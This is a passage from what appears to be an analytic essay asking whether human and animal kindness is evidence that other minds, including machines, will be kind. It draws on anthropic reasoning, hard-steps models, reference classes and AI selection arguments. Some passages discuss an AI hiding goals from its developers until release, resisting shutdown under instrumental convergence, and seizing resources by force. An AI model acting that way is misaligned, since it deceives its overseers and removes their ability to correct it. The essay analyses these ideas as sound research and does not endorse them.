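| Anna's prior | 50% | 50% |
| Observers who find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
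| Posterior with self-sampling alone | 50% | 50% |
| Civilisations like Anna's | 100 | 1 |
| Posterior with self-indication added | 99% | 1% |

If Anna uses self-sampling alone, she learns nothing, because every observer under either hypothesis would see what she sees. If she uses self-indication, she multiplies each prior by the number of observers in her position, so her odds become 100 to 1. She would get the same answer if she ignored the selection effect and treated Earth as a random planet with life, since the chance of finding intelligence there would be 10% under one hypothesis and 0.1% under the other.

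Self-indication can overwhelm almost any other evidence. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, a scientist has evidence that makes extremely rare intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as common intelligence. Someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that rare. They should also be certain that infinitely many observers like them exist, if they initially gave this any positive probability. Self-sampling avoids these results, but its implications can depend on the choice of reference class. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that self-indication strongly supports the engineering argument, while self-sampling gives it at most moderate support.

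### From how many minds there are to what they want

Carter, Shulman and Bostrom ask how often intelligent observers arise. Extending their reasoning to those observers' motives requires a further assumption about whether a species' motives affect its chance of producing observers.

Humans had to be intelligent to ask what they were like, so they were certain to find that they were intelligent, but not that they were kind. If a species of clever, uncaring animals can develop science, its members can study themselves and find no prosocial drives.

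Kindness might resemble echolocation in this respect. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets with observers. Observers can exist without echolocation, so finding it on Earth favours the 100% hypothesis by 100 to 1. Shulman draws the same contrast in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, calling it sensible to infer from sonar on Earth that sonar isn't ridiculously hard to evolve, but suspect to infer the same about intelligence.

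Human kindness is the same kind of evidence as sonar only if kindness doesn't affect whether a species produces observers. The earlier calculation about cumulative culture allowed for such an effect, but it assumed that a civilisation exists, as the self-sampling assumption does. Adding the self-indication assumption changes the results.

In that calculation, all the prosocial species became civilisations. Out of 1,000 intelligent species, 800 were prosocial if the linking claim was true, and 200 were if intelligence and kindness were unconnected.

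| Uncaring species' chance of civilisation, relative to prosocial species | Likelihood ratio with self-sampling | Likelihood ratio with self-indication added |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 | 4 |
| A tenth | 1.37 | 4 |
| None | 1 | 4 |

Self-indication compares the 800 prosocial civilisations with the 200, and the number of uncaring species that fail makes no difference. A defender of the linking claim could therefore use self-indication to avoid the problem of the filter.

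However, the result assumes that there are equally many intelligent species on both hypotheses. If there were ten times as many when intelligence and kindness are unconnected, perhaps because intelligence then has more ways to evolve, there would be 2,000 prosocial civilisations without a link and 800 with one. Self-indication would then count against the link by 2.5 to 1. It favours the hypothesis with more prosocial civilisations, whereas the linking claim is about the share of intelligent minds that are kind.

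People may also overestimate how much kindness contributed to their becoming observers. Carter warns against assuming that a trait is essential to "higher development" merely because we have it. If we had hatched with wings, he suggests, we would probably think that any advanced creature needed them. Definitions can hide the same mistake. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists prosociality among the features that often characterise human-like intelligence. If prosociality is part of the definition, every mind with human-like intelligence is prosocial, but only because of how the term is defined.

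### Lineages that did not lead to humans

The selection effect applies only partly to animals outside human ancestry. Humans and octopuses both descend from a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Human existence required some of its descendants to become intelligent, but it didn't require octopuses or crows to. Their intelligence is therefore evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to an octopus's or a crow's doesn't take extraordinary luck. The same reasoning applies to motives, so the ravens' failure to help still counts as evidence.

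Other clever animals on Earth, such as octopuses, are not a random sample of the clever animals in the universe, because they live on a planet that produced observers. Its geology and its place in the solar system may be unusually favourable to intelligence. These animals also inherited any lucky traits that evolved in the ancestors they share with humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some feature of the worm from which both humans and octopuses descend, as obscure as the light-sensitive proteins that all eyes use, may have been both very unlikely and essential to later intelligence. Observers would then always find that they descended from a worm with that feature, and any clever octopuses on their planet would have the same ancestor.

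Inherited luck could also make kindness seem more common than it is. Suppose that maternal care evolved on only one in a hundred planets with clever animals, that concern for others arises only from such care, and that observers evolve only where such care exists. A biologist on one of those planets might study three other clever lineages descended from the same caring ancestor and find concern for others in all three, even though 99% of planets with clever animals had none. Evidence from apes, elephants and whales may be misleading in the same way, because they share an inheritance of maternal care.

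Observers may also change the sample after they appear. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the niche of dominant tool-user. Mills and colleagues say researchers still debate whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If it did, it removed one of the most informative comparisons. The clever animals that remain are those that could survive alongside us, and they may differ in temperament from those that competed with us directly.

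Finally, intelligence in these lineages may work differently from ours. A chess program can beat any human using methods that don't easily extend to other tasks. Shulman and Bostrom warn that the brains of crows or octopuses may similarly rely on methods that couldn't develop into human-level intelligence. If so, these animals' motives may also be a poor guide to those of more intelligent minds.

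### The timing of evolution

When observers appeared is also informative, because they could have appeared earlier or later. Shulman points out that if intelligence had evolved in the first 1% of Earth's habitable period, that would have been strong evidence that it evolves easily. Instead it took about 4 billion years. Carter compared this with the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years and asked how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if its planet stayed habitable forever.

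If intelligence took, on average, about as long to evolve as the Sun lasts, that would be a strange coincidence, because biology and the physics of stars have little to do with each other. If the average were much shorter, humans should have appeared much sooner. Carter therefore concluded that it is much longer, which would make civilisations like ours extremely rare. Intelligence would fail to appear on most planets before their stars burned out, and where it did appear, it would usually take a good part of the available time, as it did on Earth.

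Carter explained the rarity by supposing that evolution has to pass through one or more hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the time available. If a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening per unit of time, the chance of completing n such steps by time t is roughly (λt)^n. Observers exist only where all the steps happened before the deadline, T. Among those successes, the proportion that finished by time t is

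(λt)^n / (λT)^n = (t/T)^n

Because the difficulty of the steps, λ, cancels out, observers can use the timing to estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour. If you hear only about the people who succeed, a lock that normally takes 100 hours will seem no harder than one that normally takes ten.

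The table shows how likely observers are to appear as early as humans did. The middle column uses Carter's figures. The last column uses more recent estimates that the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, which would mean that about 80% of the available time has passed.

| Hard steps | 40% of the time has passed | 80% of the time has passed |
|---|---|---|
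| 1 | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 6% | 51% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 21% |

Carter settled on one or two hard steps, and suggested the origin of the genetic code and the final development of the human brain as candidates. The later estimates allow for several more.

Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. That one step could still have been very unlikely. If shared care of the young happened to arise in an ape that was already clever, and only this combination could lead to civilisation, humans would be certain to find it in their own past and couldn't tell from its timing how unlikely it had been.

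### A history without hard steps

In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They consider five common candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest. This spacing fits the hard-steps model, but they think the environment could have produced the same pattern.

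Carter had found it hard to think of any reason why humans would have taken so long to evolve if the process were easy. Mills and colleagues propose that humans evolved late because Earth long lacked the conditions they needed. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need an atmosphere with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so humans could have lived on Earth for only the last 9% of its history.

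The main reason to think the steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. The first species to make a breakthrough may occupy the niche and prevent others from repeating it. It may also destroy the conditions that made the breakthrough possible. Photosynthesis, for example, filled the air with oxygen, and life could not have begun as it did in such air. Or the breakthrough may have happened several times, but all but one of the resulting lineages died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella*, for example, acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out more than half a billion years ago, biologists would probably never have learned of them.

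Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they note that the environmental changes might themselves have been improbable. If their proposal is right, oxygen should be common in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets, which astronomers could test. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a response on Hanson's blog, argues that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps explains most of the relevant facts reasonably well.

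If Mills and colleagues are right, civilisations may be fairly common. Their argument is about oxygen and the history of life, so it gives no reason to expect those civilisations to be kind. But knowing whether humans are a good guide to other civilisations is more important if there are many of them.

### Are humans typical observers?

Self-sampling treats humans as a random sample from a population of observers. Physicists dispute whether this is legitimate. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki argued in 2007 against assuming that we are typical, and Don Page defended the assumption.

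One reason to doubt typicality is that it lets people reject theories without investigating them. Suppose one theory says that the oceans inside icy moons contain a thousand intelligent observers for every one that lives on land, and a rival theory says they contain none. A random observer would have about one chance in a thousand of living on land under the first theory, and would be certain to live on land under the second. People live on land, so they could reject the first theory by about 1,000 to 1 without sending a probe to any moon. Self-indication would cancel this result, because the first theory also has about a thousand times as many observers, but self-indication has extreme consequences of its own.

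The case for typicality is that science seems to need something like it. Shulman and Bostrom note that in an infinite universe with enough variety, every possible observation is made by someone. Two theories of such a universe would both predict that someone sees what we see, so to test them we have to ask how likely we would be to see it ourselves.

The inference from human kindness to other minds depends on this dispute. If humans are a random draw from civilisations and there is no filter, the likelihood ratio from human kindness is 4, using the earlier figures of 80% with a link and 20% without one. Someone who won't assume typicality might instead use only the fact that at least one kind civilisation exists. If there is just one civilisation, the ratio is still 4. If there are ten, the chance that at least one is kind is almost 100% with a link and 89% without one, so the ratio falls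 to about 1.1. With a hundred civilisations, human kindness provides almost no evidence.

Dropping the typicality assumption would weaken the evidence from animals in the same way, because a large enough universe would contain a planet with helpful marmosets and unhelpful ravens under either hypothesis. This is a good reason to keep some form of the assumption. A paper listed in the *Preprint archive*, a collection of work on anthropic reasoning, recommends that we consider ourselves typical of any reference class we belong to unless we have evidence otherwise, in which case we should narrow the class.

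Narrowing the reference class can also make human kindness useless as evidence. If the class includes only kind observers, all its members are kind whether or not intelligence is linked to kindness. To learn anything from human kindness, a defender of the claim that the two are linked has to treat humans as typical of a class that could also include unkind observers.

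## Which minds the sample can represent

Even if humans and octopuses are typical minds, what we can infer from them depends on which class they are typical of. Suppose divers discover a clever species of octopus that lives in groups, and Anna wants to estimate how likely it is to have prosocial drives. Of the six clever lineages that biologists usually list, apes, elephants, toothed whales and parrots show at least tentative signs of such drives. If Anna classes the octopus as a clever animal, she might put the chance at four in six, or 67%. If she classes it as a clever social animal, she can leave out the other cephalopods and put the chance at four in five, or 80%. If she classes it as a cephalopod, she has no examples of prosocial drives. The octopus belongs to all three classes, and these figures don't determine which one she should use.

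Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Here the narrowest class would be clever social cephalopods, but nobody has studied enough of them to produce such statistics. When two classes overlap and there are no data on the overlap, he thought no formal rule could choose between them and the only remedy was to collect more data.

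Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects rival theories of probability as well as the theory that probabilities are frequencies, which people often single out. The only exceptions are theories too uninformative to guide decisions. He proposes that all probabilities are conditional. On this view, the octopus has one probability of being kind given that it is a cephalopod and another given that it is social. There is no further fact about how probable its kindness really is, but Anna still has to decide which probability to act on.

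Anyone who uses animals as evidence about machines has to make the same decision.

| Class | Humans | Most octopuses | A machine trained by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved minds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Social minds | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Learning systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All possible minds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A defender of the linking claim needs a class that includes both animals and machines, such as learning systems. But humans can belong to that class without being a good sample of it. Norwegians are Europeans, for example, but a poll of a thousand Norwegians would reveal little about opinion in Portugal.

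A critic will prefer to generalize only to evolved minds, which excludes machines. The critic must then explain why having evolved matters to kindness when other shared features don't. For example, all known animals also live on a planet with one large moon, but nobody treats that as a reason to avoid drawing conclusions about minds on planets with two.

### The space of possible minds

The largest class in the table is the hardest to use. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, pictures it as a map. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. Around the dot is a region of minds smarter than ours but still recognizably people, and around that is a region of everything such people might grow into. The rest of the map contains stranger minds, including many possible AIs.

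Yudkowsky concludes that asking what AIs will do is a trick question, because possible AIs vary too much for one answer to cover them all. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. Phil Goetz, commenting on the post, agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought this argument was invalid. He argued that sharing the word "the" doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a foreign-language play.

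Yudkowsky, like Arbital, counts the minds that a given number of bits can describe, and he warns against saying either that all minds do something or that none do. Others have drawn a stronger conclusion from the same picture. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes their argument that the space of motives is enormous and only a tiny part of it is compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence picked at random would almost certainly be dangerous.

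This argument needs a measure, which is a rule for how much each part of the space of possible minds counts. Without one, "most possible minds" has no fixed meaning. The share of whole numbers that are even, for example, depends on the order in which we count them. In the usual order, it approaches a half. If we count two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on), every number still appears exactly once, but the share approaches a third.

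Limiting the length of the description makes the number of minds finite, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that descriptions are N bits long, and that a certain mind uses only the first n bits, because its program marks its own end and ignores whatever follows. The remaining bits can take any values, so this mind has 2^(N−n) descriptions out of 2^N. Its share is

2^(N−n) / 2^N = 2^(−n)

Each extra bit needed to specify a mind halves its share of possible minds. If adding a desire for paperclips to a planning program takes 100 bits and adding concern for people takes 1,000, paperclip maximizers outnumber kind minds by 2^900 to 1. But the number of bits depends on the programming language. In a language where concern for people is a built-in 10-bit command and the desire for paperclips still takes 100 bits, kind minds outnumber paperclip maximizers by 2^90 to 1.

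There is no neutral language to compare the second one with, even if it looks rigged. Mathematicians have proved that changing the language changes each program's share by at most some fixed factor, but that factor can be as large as the ones in this example.

It would make more sense to weight minds by how likely they are to come into existence. Almost all possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet almost all the books in a library are readable, because authors don't choose letters at random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues similarly that nearly all AI developers want a machine whose motives are compatible with human life, and that this may matter more than how rare such motives are among possible minds. Developers may fail to get what they want, just as books contain unintended errors, but how often they fail depends on engineering and can't be inferred from the number of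 possible minds.

The lack of a measure is just as much a problem for a defender who says that minds in general tend to be kind. The correlation version of the linking claim avoids this problem because it concerns only minds that actually come to exist, but it requires the defender to say something about how those minds arise.

### When a pattern may be extended

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that some patterns support predictions and others don't, even when they fit the evidence equally well. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, other pieces probably do too, but one man in a room being a third son is no reason to think the other men are. Goodman used the word "projectible" for properties we can extend to new cases.

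His best-known example is the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. We expect emeralds that nobody examines before the date to be green if we extend "green", but blue if we extend "grue".

A critic of the linking claim can do the same with kindness. Call a mind "evokind" if it evolved and is kind, or if it didn't evolve and is indifferent. Every kind animal is also evokind, so we can't learn from animals whether clever minds tend to be kind or tend to be evokind, and the two hypotheses predict opposite things about machines. Goodman's solution was to prefer words with a long record of use in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. "Kind" is far more entrenched than "evokind", but its record comes entirely from people and other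 animals. "Evokind" is also less arbitrary than "grue", because natural selection can shape motives, whereas the date on which someone examines an emerald has no effect on its colour.

The philosopher of biology John Beatty offered a more specific test in 1995. He argued that generalisations about living things come in two sorts. Some follow from mathematics, physics or chemistry. For instance, small warm bodies lose heat faster for their weight than large ones, and this would be true of animals on any planet. The others describe what evolution happened to produce. One example is Mendel's rule that a parent's two copies of a gene have equal chances of reaching its offspring. The rule depends on how cells divide, which evolved, and some genes have evolved ways to be passed on more than half the time.

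Like heat loss, Hamilton's rule extends beyond the animals we have sampled, because it is mathematics about anything that copies itself with variation. The kindness of apes looks more like Mendel's rule, which is a result of one history. If that kindness came from maternal care and group life, a different history could have produced clever animals without it. To show that intelligence and kindness are linked more generally, a defender would have to show that something in reasoning itself produces concern for others.

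John Norton's material theory of induction (2003) explains why no general rule settles such cases. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, but we can't conclude that all wax melts at 91°C because a few samples do. The two arguments have the same form, but chemistry supports only the first, because samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

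For Norton, we need a background fact to infer from kindness in animals that other minds will be kind. Similar selection pressures often produce similar traits, which plausibly supports the inference for an alien species that evolved in groups and cared for its young. For a machine, the fact would have to be that intelligence is enough to produce kindness, which is what is in dispute. Without that fact, Anna should keep her prior for machines. She shouldn't conclude that they will be unkind, because that conclusion would also need a background fact.

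### If only evolution can produce intelligence

Bostrom takes the shared origin of all known minds as a reason to doubt that other minds would resemble them, since a different origin might produce different motives. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the shared origin could equally be a reason to expect a resemblance. Perhaps intelligence can only come from evolution or a process that closely imitates it, such as simulating evolution or copying a brain digitally. Every intelligent mind would then have whatever traits that process produces.

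A feature shared by every natural example may or may not appear in manufactured ones. Until the 1950s, all the diamonds people used came from nature. Manufactured diamonds turned out to be just as hard, because hardness comes from the crystal structure. Birds, bats and insects all flap their wings, but aeroplanes fly without flapping. Nobody could have told which features a manufactured version would keep just from knowing that every earlier example was natural.

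The fact that all known minds evolved was also only weak evidence that evolution alone can produce intelligence. Before anyone had seriously tried to build a mind, all known minds would have been evolved ones whether or not other routes existed, so the observation barely favored either hypothesis. Language models now count against the strict claim that intelligence must evolve directly. They are compatible with the looser claim that it must come from evolution at least indirectly, because they learned from the writing of evolved minds.

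The essay also suggests that intelligence might require a social motive, because modelling social behaviour may be impossible, or much harder, without some real sense of social responsibility. It argues that psychopaths are not a counterexample because no known human lacks such instincts entirely. That may be true, but callous people are about as intelligent as others, so any such requirement must be easy to meet.

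Even if copying evolution is the easiest route to a powerful machine, it may not remain the only one. According to the essay, motives might converge strongly in the short term and much less in the long run, but short-term convergence could be enough if the first powerful machines were friendly and could hold off later ones.

### From animal aggression to machine takeover

Zador and LeCun (2019), in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argue that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate any more than horns do. Intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors to gain rank and have offspring. The survival instinct came from natural selection, which AI never went through. In their view, people confuse intelligence with the drive for dominance when they reason that, because humans are the cleverest species and dominate the others, a cleverer machine would try to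 dominate us.

Zador and LeCun suggest that we might see things differently if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. They infer that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence. A few species can't establish that, for the same reasons they can't establish the linking claim. Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* likewise blames the fear of a robot takeover on a muddled idea of intelligence, influenced in part by Nietzsche's will to power.

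Anyone who discounts animal kindness because natural selection produced it must discount animal aggression too. We would be equally likely to see clever, aggressive animals whether intelligence brings aggression in all minds or only in evolved ones, so the likelihood ratio is again exactly 1. Likewise, an optimist who dismisses chimpanzee violence because machines didn't evolve can't cite chimpanzee consolation as a reason to trust machines. Zador and LeCun don't make this mistake, since they hold that intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

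Hendrycks (2023) reaches the pessimistic conclusion differently, arguing in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. Selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy whatever succeeds.

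Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear. Similarly, a company whose AI follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" may outperform one whose AI follows "don't break the law".

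Hendrycks does consider the processes that made animals cooperative, but he expects them to work among AIs and leave humans out. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer in return. Kin selection wouldn't help either, since we are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows.

### Breeding and going feral

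Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The result depends on who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet the conditions too, and breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that natural selection isn't limited to biology, makes the disagreement precise. If copies are identical to their originals, the change in the average of a trait z is

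Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w is the number of copies that each individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and the covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose there are three AI systems with selfishness scores of 0, 1 and 2, so the average is 1.

| Selfishness | Copies if selfishness helps a system spread | Copies if developers reject selfish systems |
|---|---|---|
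| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Average selfishness of the copies | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Both columns are natural selection by Lewontin's definition. The equation doesn't say which column describes the AI industry.

Boudry and Friederich think the last column is more likely while people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. Competition needn't change this, since airlines compete partly on safety and flying has become much safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has many uses and its inner workings are hard to understand. But breeders improved crops for centuries without knowing about DNA, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

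Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal machines. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, they would be like animals that have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

The weak point in the comparison with dog breeding is that a dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for, while a sufficiently aware AI might, and could behave well until its developers had released it. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide its motives only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. But a system with no survival instinct could still have a reason to hide a goal that its developers would remove if they found it.

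In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that today's AI has no goals of its own. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves or die, and natural selection has given them many internal checks that stand in for selection by correcting mistakes before they are fatal. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. An AI system does nothing to maintain its own power supply, and it takes its goals from its users. Since developers and users select AI for usefulness, Heylighen expects it to be too eager to please rather than domineering.

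Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for evolved minds, because their knowledge and values developed together. An animal's senses pick out what matters to its survival and ignore most of the rest. This is a good reason to think that evolved intelligence comes with values of some kind. But it gives the linking claim little support, because Heylighen says the values natural selection promotes are fundamentally selfish.

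Heylighen thinks language models acquire human values from human writing, which makes ethical answers more probable than unethical ones. But he also observes that history is full of wars, coups and poisonings, and people have written about those at length. He therefore needs a further reason to think that models absorb kindness from text but not ambition.

### Deriving motives from goals

The best reason to expect machines to seek power is that staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal. Whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips or cure malaria, it will achieve less if someone switches it off. This argument, which Steve Omohundro and Bostrom made and which is known as instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on evidence from animals. Boudry and Friederich mention it but set it aside, so their reply to Hendrycks doesn't rebut it.

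A simple case shows how the derivation works. Suppose an agent can take a lift to one room or enter a hall that leads to three others. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will choose the hall three times out of four. Let the single room stand for being switched off and the others for things the agent could do while running. If there are 99 such things, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off under 99% of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

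"99% of goals" relies on a measure, just as "most possible minds" does. The assumption here is more modest, because it requires only that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. But developers who train a machine to accept being switched off are trying to make that assumption false. The argument therefore shows what to expect if developers don't try this or don't succeed.

Heylighen objects that no agent could pursue such aims systematically. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. Listing every possible obstacle to making paperclips, from termites to sunspots, would be even harder. He concludes that real intelligence needs many competing values to pick out what is relevant, so a machine with one overriding goal would not be very capable.

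This rules out perfect planning, but instrumental convergence doesn't require it. Chess programs can't examine every sequence of moves either, yet they pursue the single goal of winning and beat every human. They protect their queens without any instinct to do so, because losing a queen usually makes winning harder. Heylighen is right that chess is much simpler than the world, but a machine wouldn't need a complete list of obstacles to recognize that being switched off is one.

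A defender of the linking claim can argue that cooperation follows from having a goal in the same way, and to some extent it does. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make either 100 chips or 100 solar panels, and a person can make either 1 chip or 10 panels. The machine is better at both, but it gains by trading 5 chips for 10 of the person's panels, because in the time it would take to make those panels it can make 10 chips. The person also gains, getting 5 chips for an hour's work instead of 1. Almost any goal would give the machine a reason to make this trade.

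But the trade saves the machine only 5 chips an hour. If it could make 50 more chips an hour by safely seizing the person's land and materials, it would have the same reason to use force as any much stronger player. Resources are useful to an agent however weak its neighbours are, whereas the usefulness of cooperation depends on their strength. The derivation also shows only that cooperation can be useful as a means, not that the agent would have a prosocial drive.

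There is one way to derive a motive to care about others. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that real feelings can benefit the person who has them when others can detect them, because people prefer partners who won't cheat even when cheating would be profitable. If people could reliably read a machine's motives and refused to deal with any machine that didn't care about them, a machine with almost any goal would have a reason to become one that did, but only for as long as it needed their business.

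## How much evidence a single case gives

If the right reference class is civilisations, meaning species that have built up science, the sample has one member. People kill billions of animals a year for food, but also pass laws against cruelty and spend money protecting species that are of no use to them. If a kind civilisation is one that would give up at least a tiny share of its resources so that weaker creatures can have what they want, humanity probably qualifies. We want to know how likely the next civilisation is to be kind.

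### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for questions like this in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

One kind civilisation out of one gives 2/3. With no civilisations to go on, the rule gives 1/2.

The rule assumes a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of kind civilisations, p, as equally likely. Finding a kind civilisation then favours each value of p in proportion to p. The probability density changes from 1 to 2p, and the average value of p becomes

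∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

A uniform prior on the fraction of civilisations that are kind is less neutral than it sounds, because it implies 99% confidence, before any are observed, that the fraction exceeds 1%. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, calls such a prior "actually quite informative" because it gives so little weight to extreme values.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, show how far a single case can mislead. They imagine a woman who has spent her life in a jail cell, where she has read about countries but never learned their populations. If she starts with a uniform prior and knows only that she was born in Wales, she should think it 75% likely that Wales has more people than the United States. Someone born in Monaco and in the same situation would conclude the same about Monaco. The reasoning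 is sound, and few people go as badly wrong as the Monégasque because few people are born in Monaco. But humans can't tell from one case whether they are in the Monégasque's position.

Other priors give very different answers. Statisticians often use the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). After one success, the mean becomes (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). The sum a + b measures how firmly someone holds the prior, as if they had already seen that many cases.

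| Prior | Before any case | After one kind civilisation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), a weak 50% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Beta(50, 50), a firm 50% | 50% | 50.5% | 51% |
| Beta(0.02, 1.98), a weak 1% | 1% | 34% | 50.5% |
| Beta(1, 99), a firm 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Two people who both start at 1% can therefore end up at 34% and 2% after learning the same fact. If m is the mean of the prior and v its variance, the chance that the first civilisation is kind is m, and the chance that the first two both are is m² + v. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next civilisation is kind, given that the first one was:

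m + v/m

The size of the update depends on v, which is large when someone has little idea what the true share is. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that all civilisations are kind and a 99% chance that none are would become certain that all are after seeing one kind civilisation. Someone who already knows that exactly 1% of civilisations are kind would learn nothing about the share from seeing one, just as a lottery's organisers, who know how many tickets win, learn nothing about the odds from seeing a winning ticket.

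Someone who doesn't know what makes a species kind should therefore change their estimate a lot in light of the human case, provided that uncaring species could also have reached civilisation. If a cultural filter would have stopped them, the evidence is weaker. To keep their estimate near 1%, they need some knowledge of how kindness arises that makes a low share of kind species likely.

### The contingency argument

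Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the race to build superintelligence, argue that human kindness came from particular features of primate brains and human history. They make this argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Human empathy evolved in groups full of alliances and betrayals, where it helped to predict what others would do. Brains are very hard to predict, but each of our ancestors had a brain much like its neighbours' and could use it as a template, imagining what it would think in their place. This imagining also affected the ancestor's own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. A machine doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about human pain in some other way.

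People's feelings towards relatives and allies, such as friendship, romantic love and family love, blurred together into general goodwill because they evolved before our ancestors were clever enough to work out explicitly whom it benefited them to help. Aliens who were better at mathematics before they began living in large groups might have evolved more exact instincts that distinguished a relative who shared 50% of their inheritance from one who shared 12.5%. They might then help only their kin and those they had made a deal with.

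The last part of the argument is about moral history. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the campaign against slavery owed much to the Christian belief that God made everyone and that all souls have equal standing. This belief also gave Christians a reason to send missionaries, which helped it spread. They would like to think that people would have come to value everyone equally without this belief, but they doubt that history supports this.

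Some of these causes are more peculiar to humans than others. The members of any species have similar brains, so a social species on another planet could use the same shortcut to predict one another. Universal concern also has sources other than Christianity. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial care for everyone in the fifth century BC, and early Buddhists taught compassion for all living things. But these traditions were all human, so they show only that human brains can arrive at such ideas in several ways.

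Yudkowsky and Soares compare kindness to the blood in an arm to explain why the reasons for human kindness might not apply to machines. Someone who had studied only biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and a supply of oxygen-rich fluid. But robot arms work well with metal and electricity, because engineers have other ways to solve the problem that blood evolved to solve. The analogy helps if kindness is like blood, but kindness might instead be like joints, which robot arms also have.

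Yudkowsky and Soares are less pessimistic about aliens than about machines. They write that they would be "only saddened, not shocked" to find that perhaps 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They consider this figure believable, but it is not their best estimate. They also arrived at it knowing that humans are kind, so taking 1% as a prior and then updating it on humanity would count the same evidence twice. *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, another part of the supplement, adds that even rerunning primate evolution might not produce kindness again.

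### Christiano's reply

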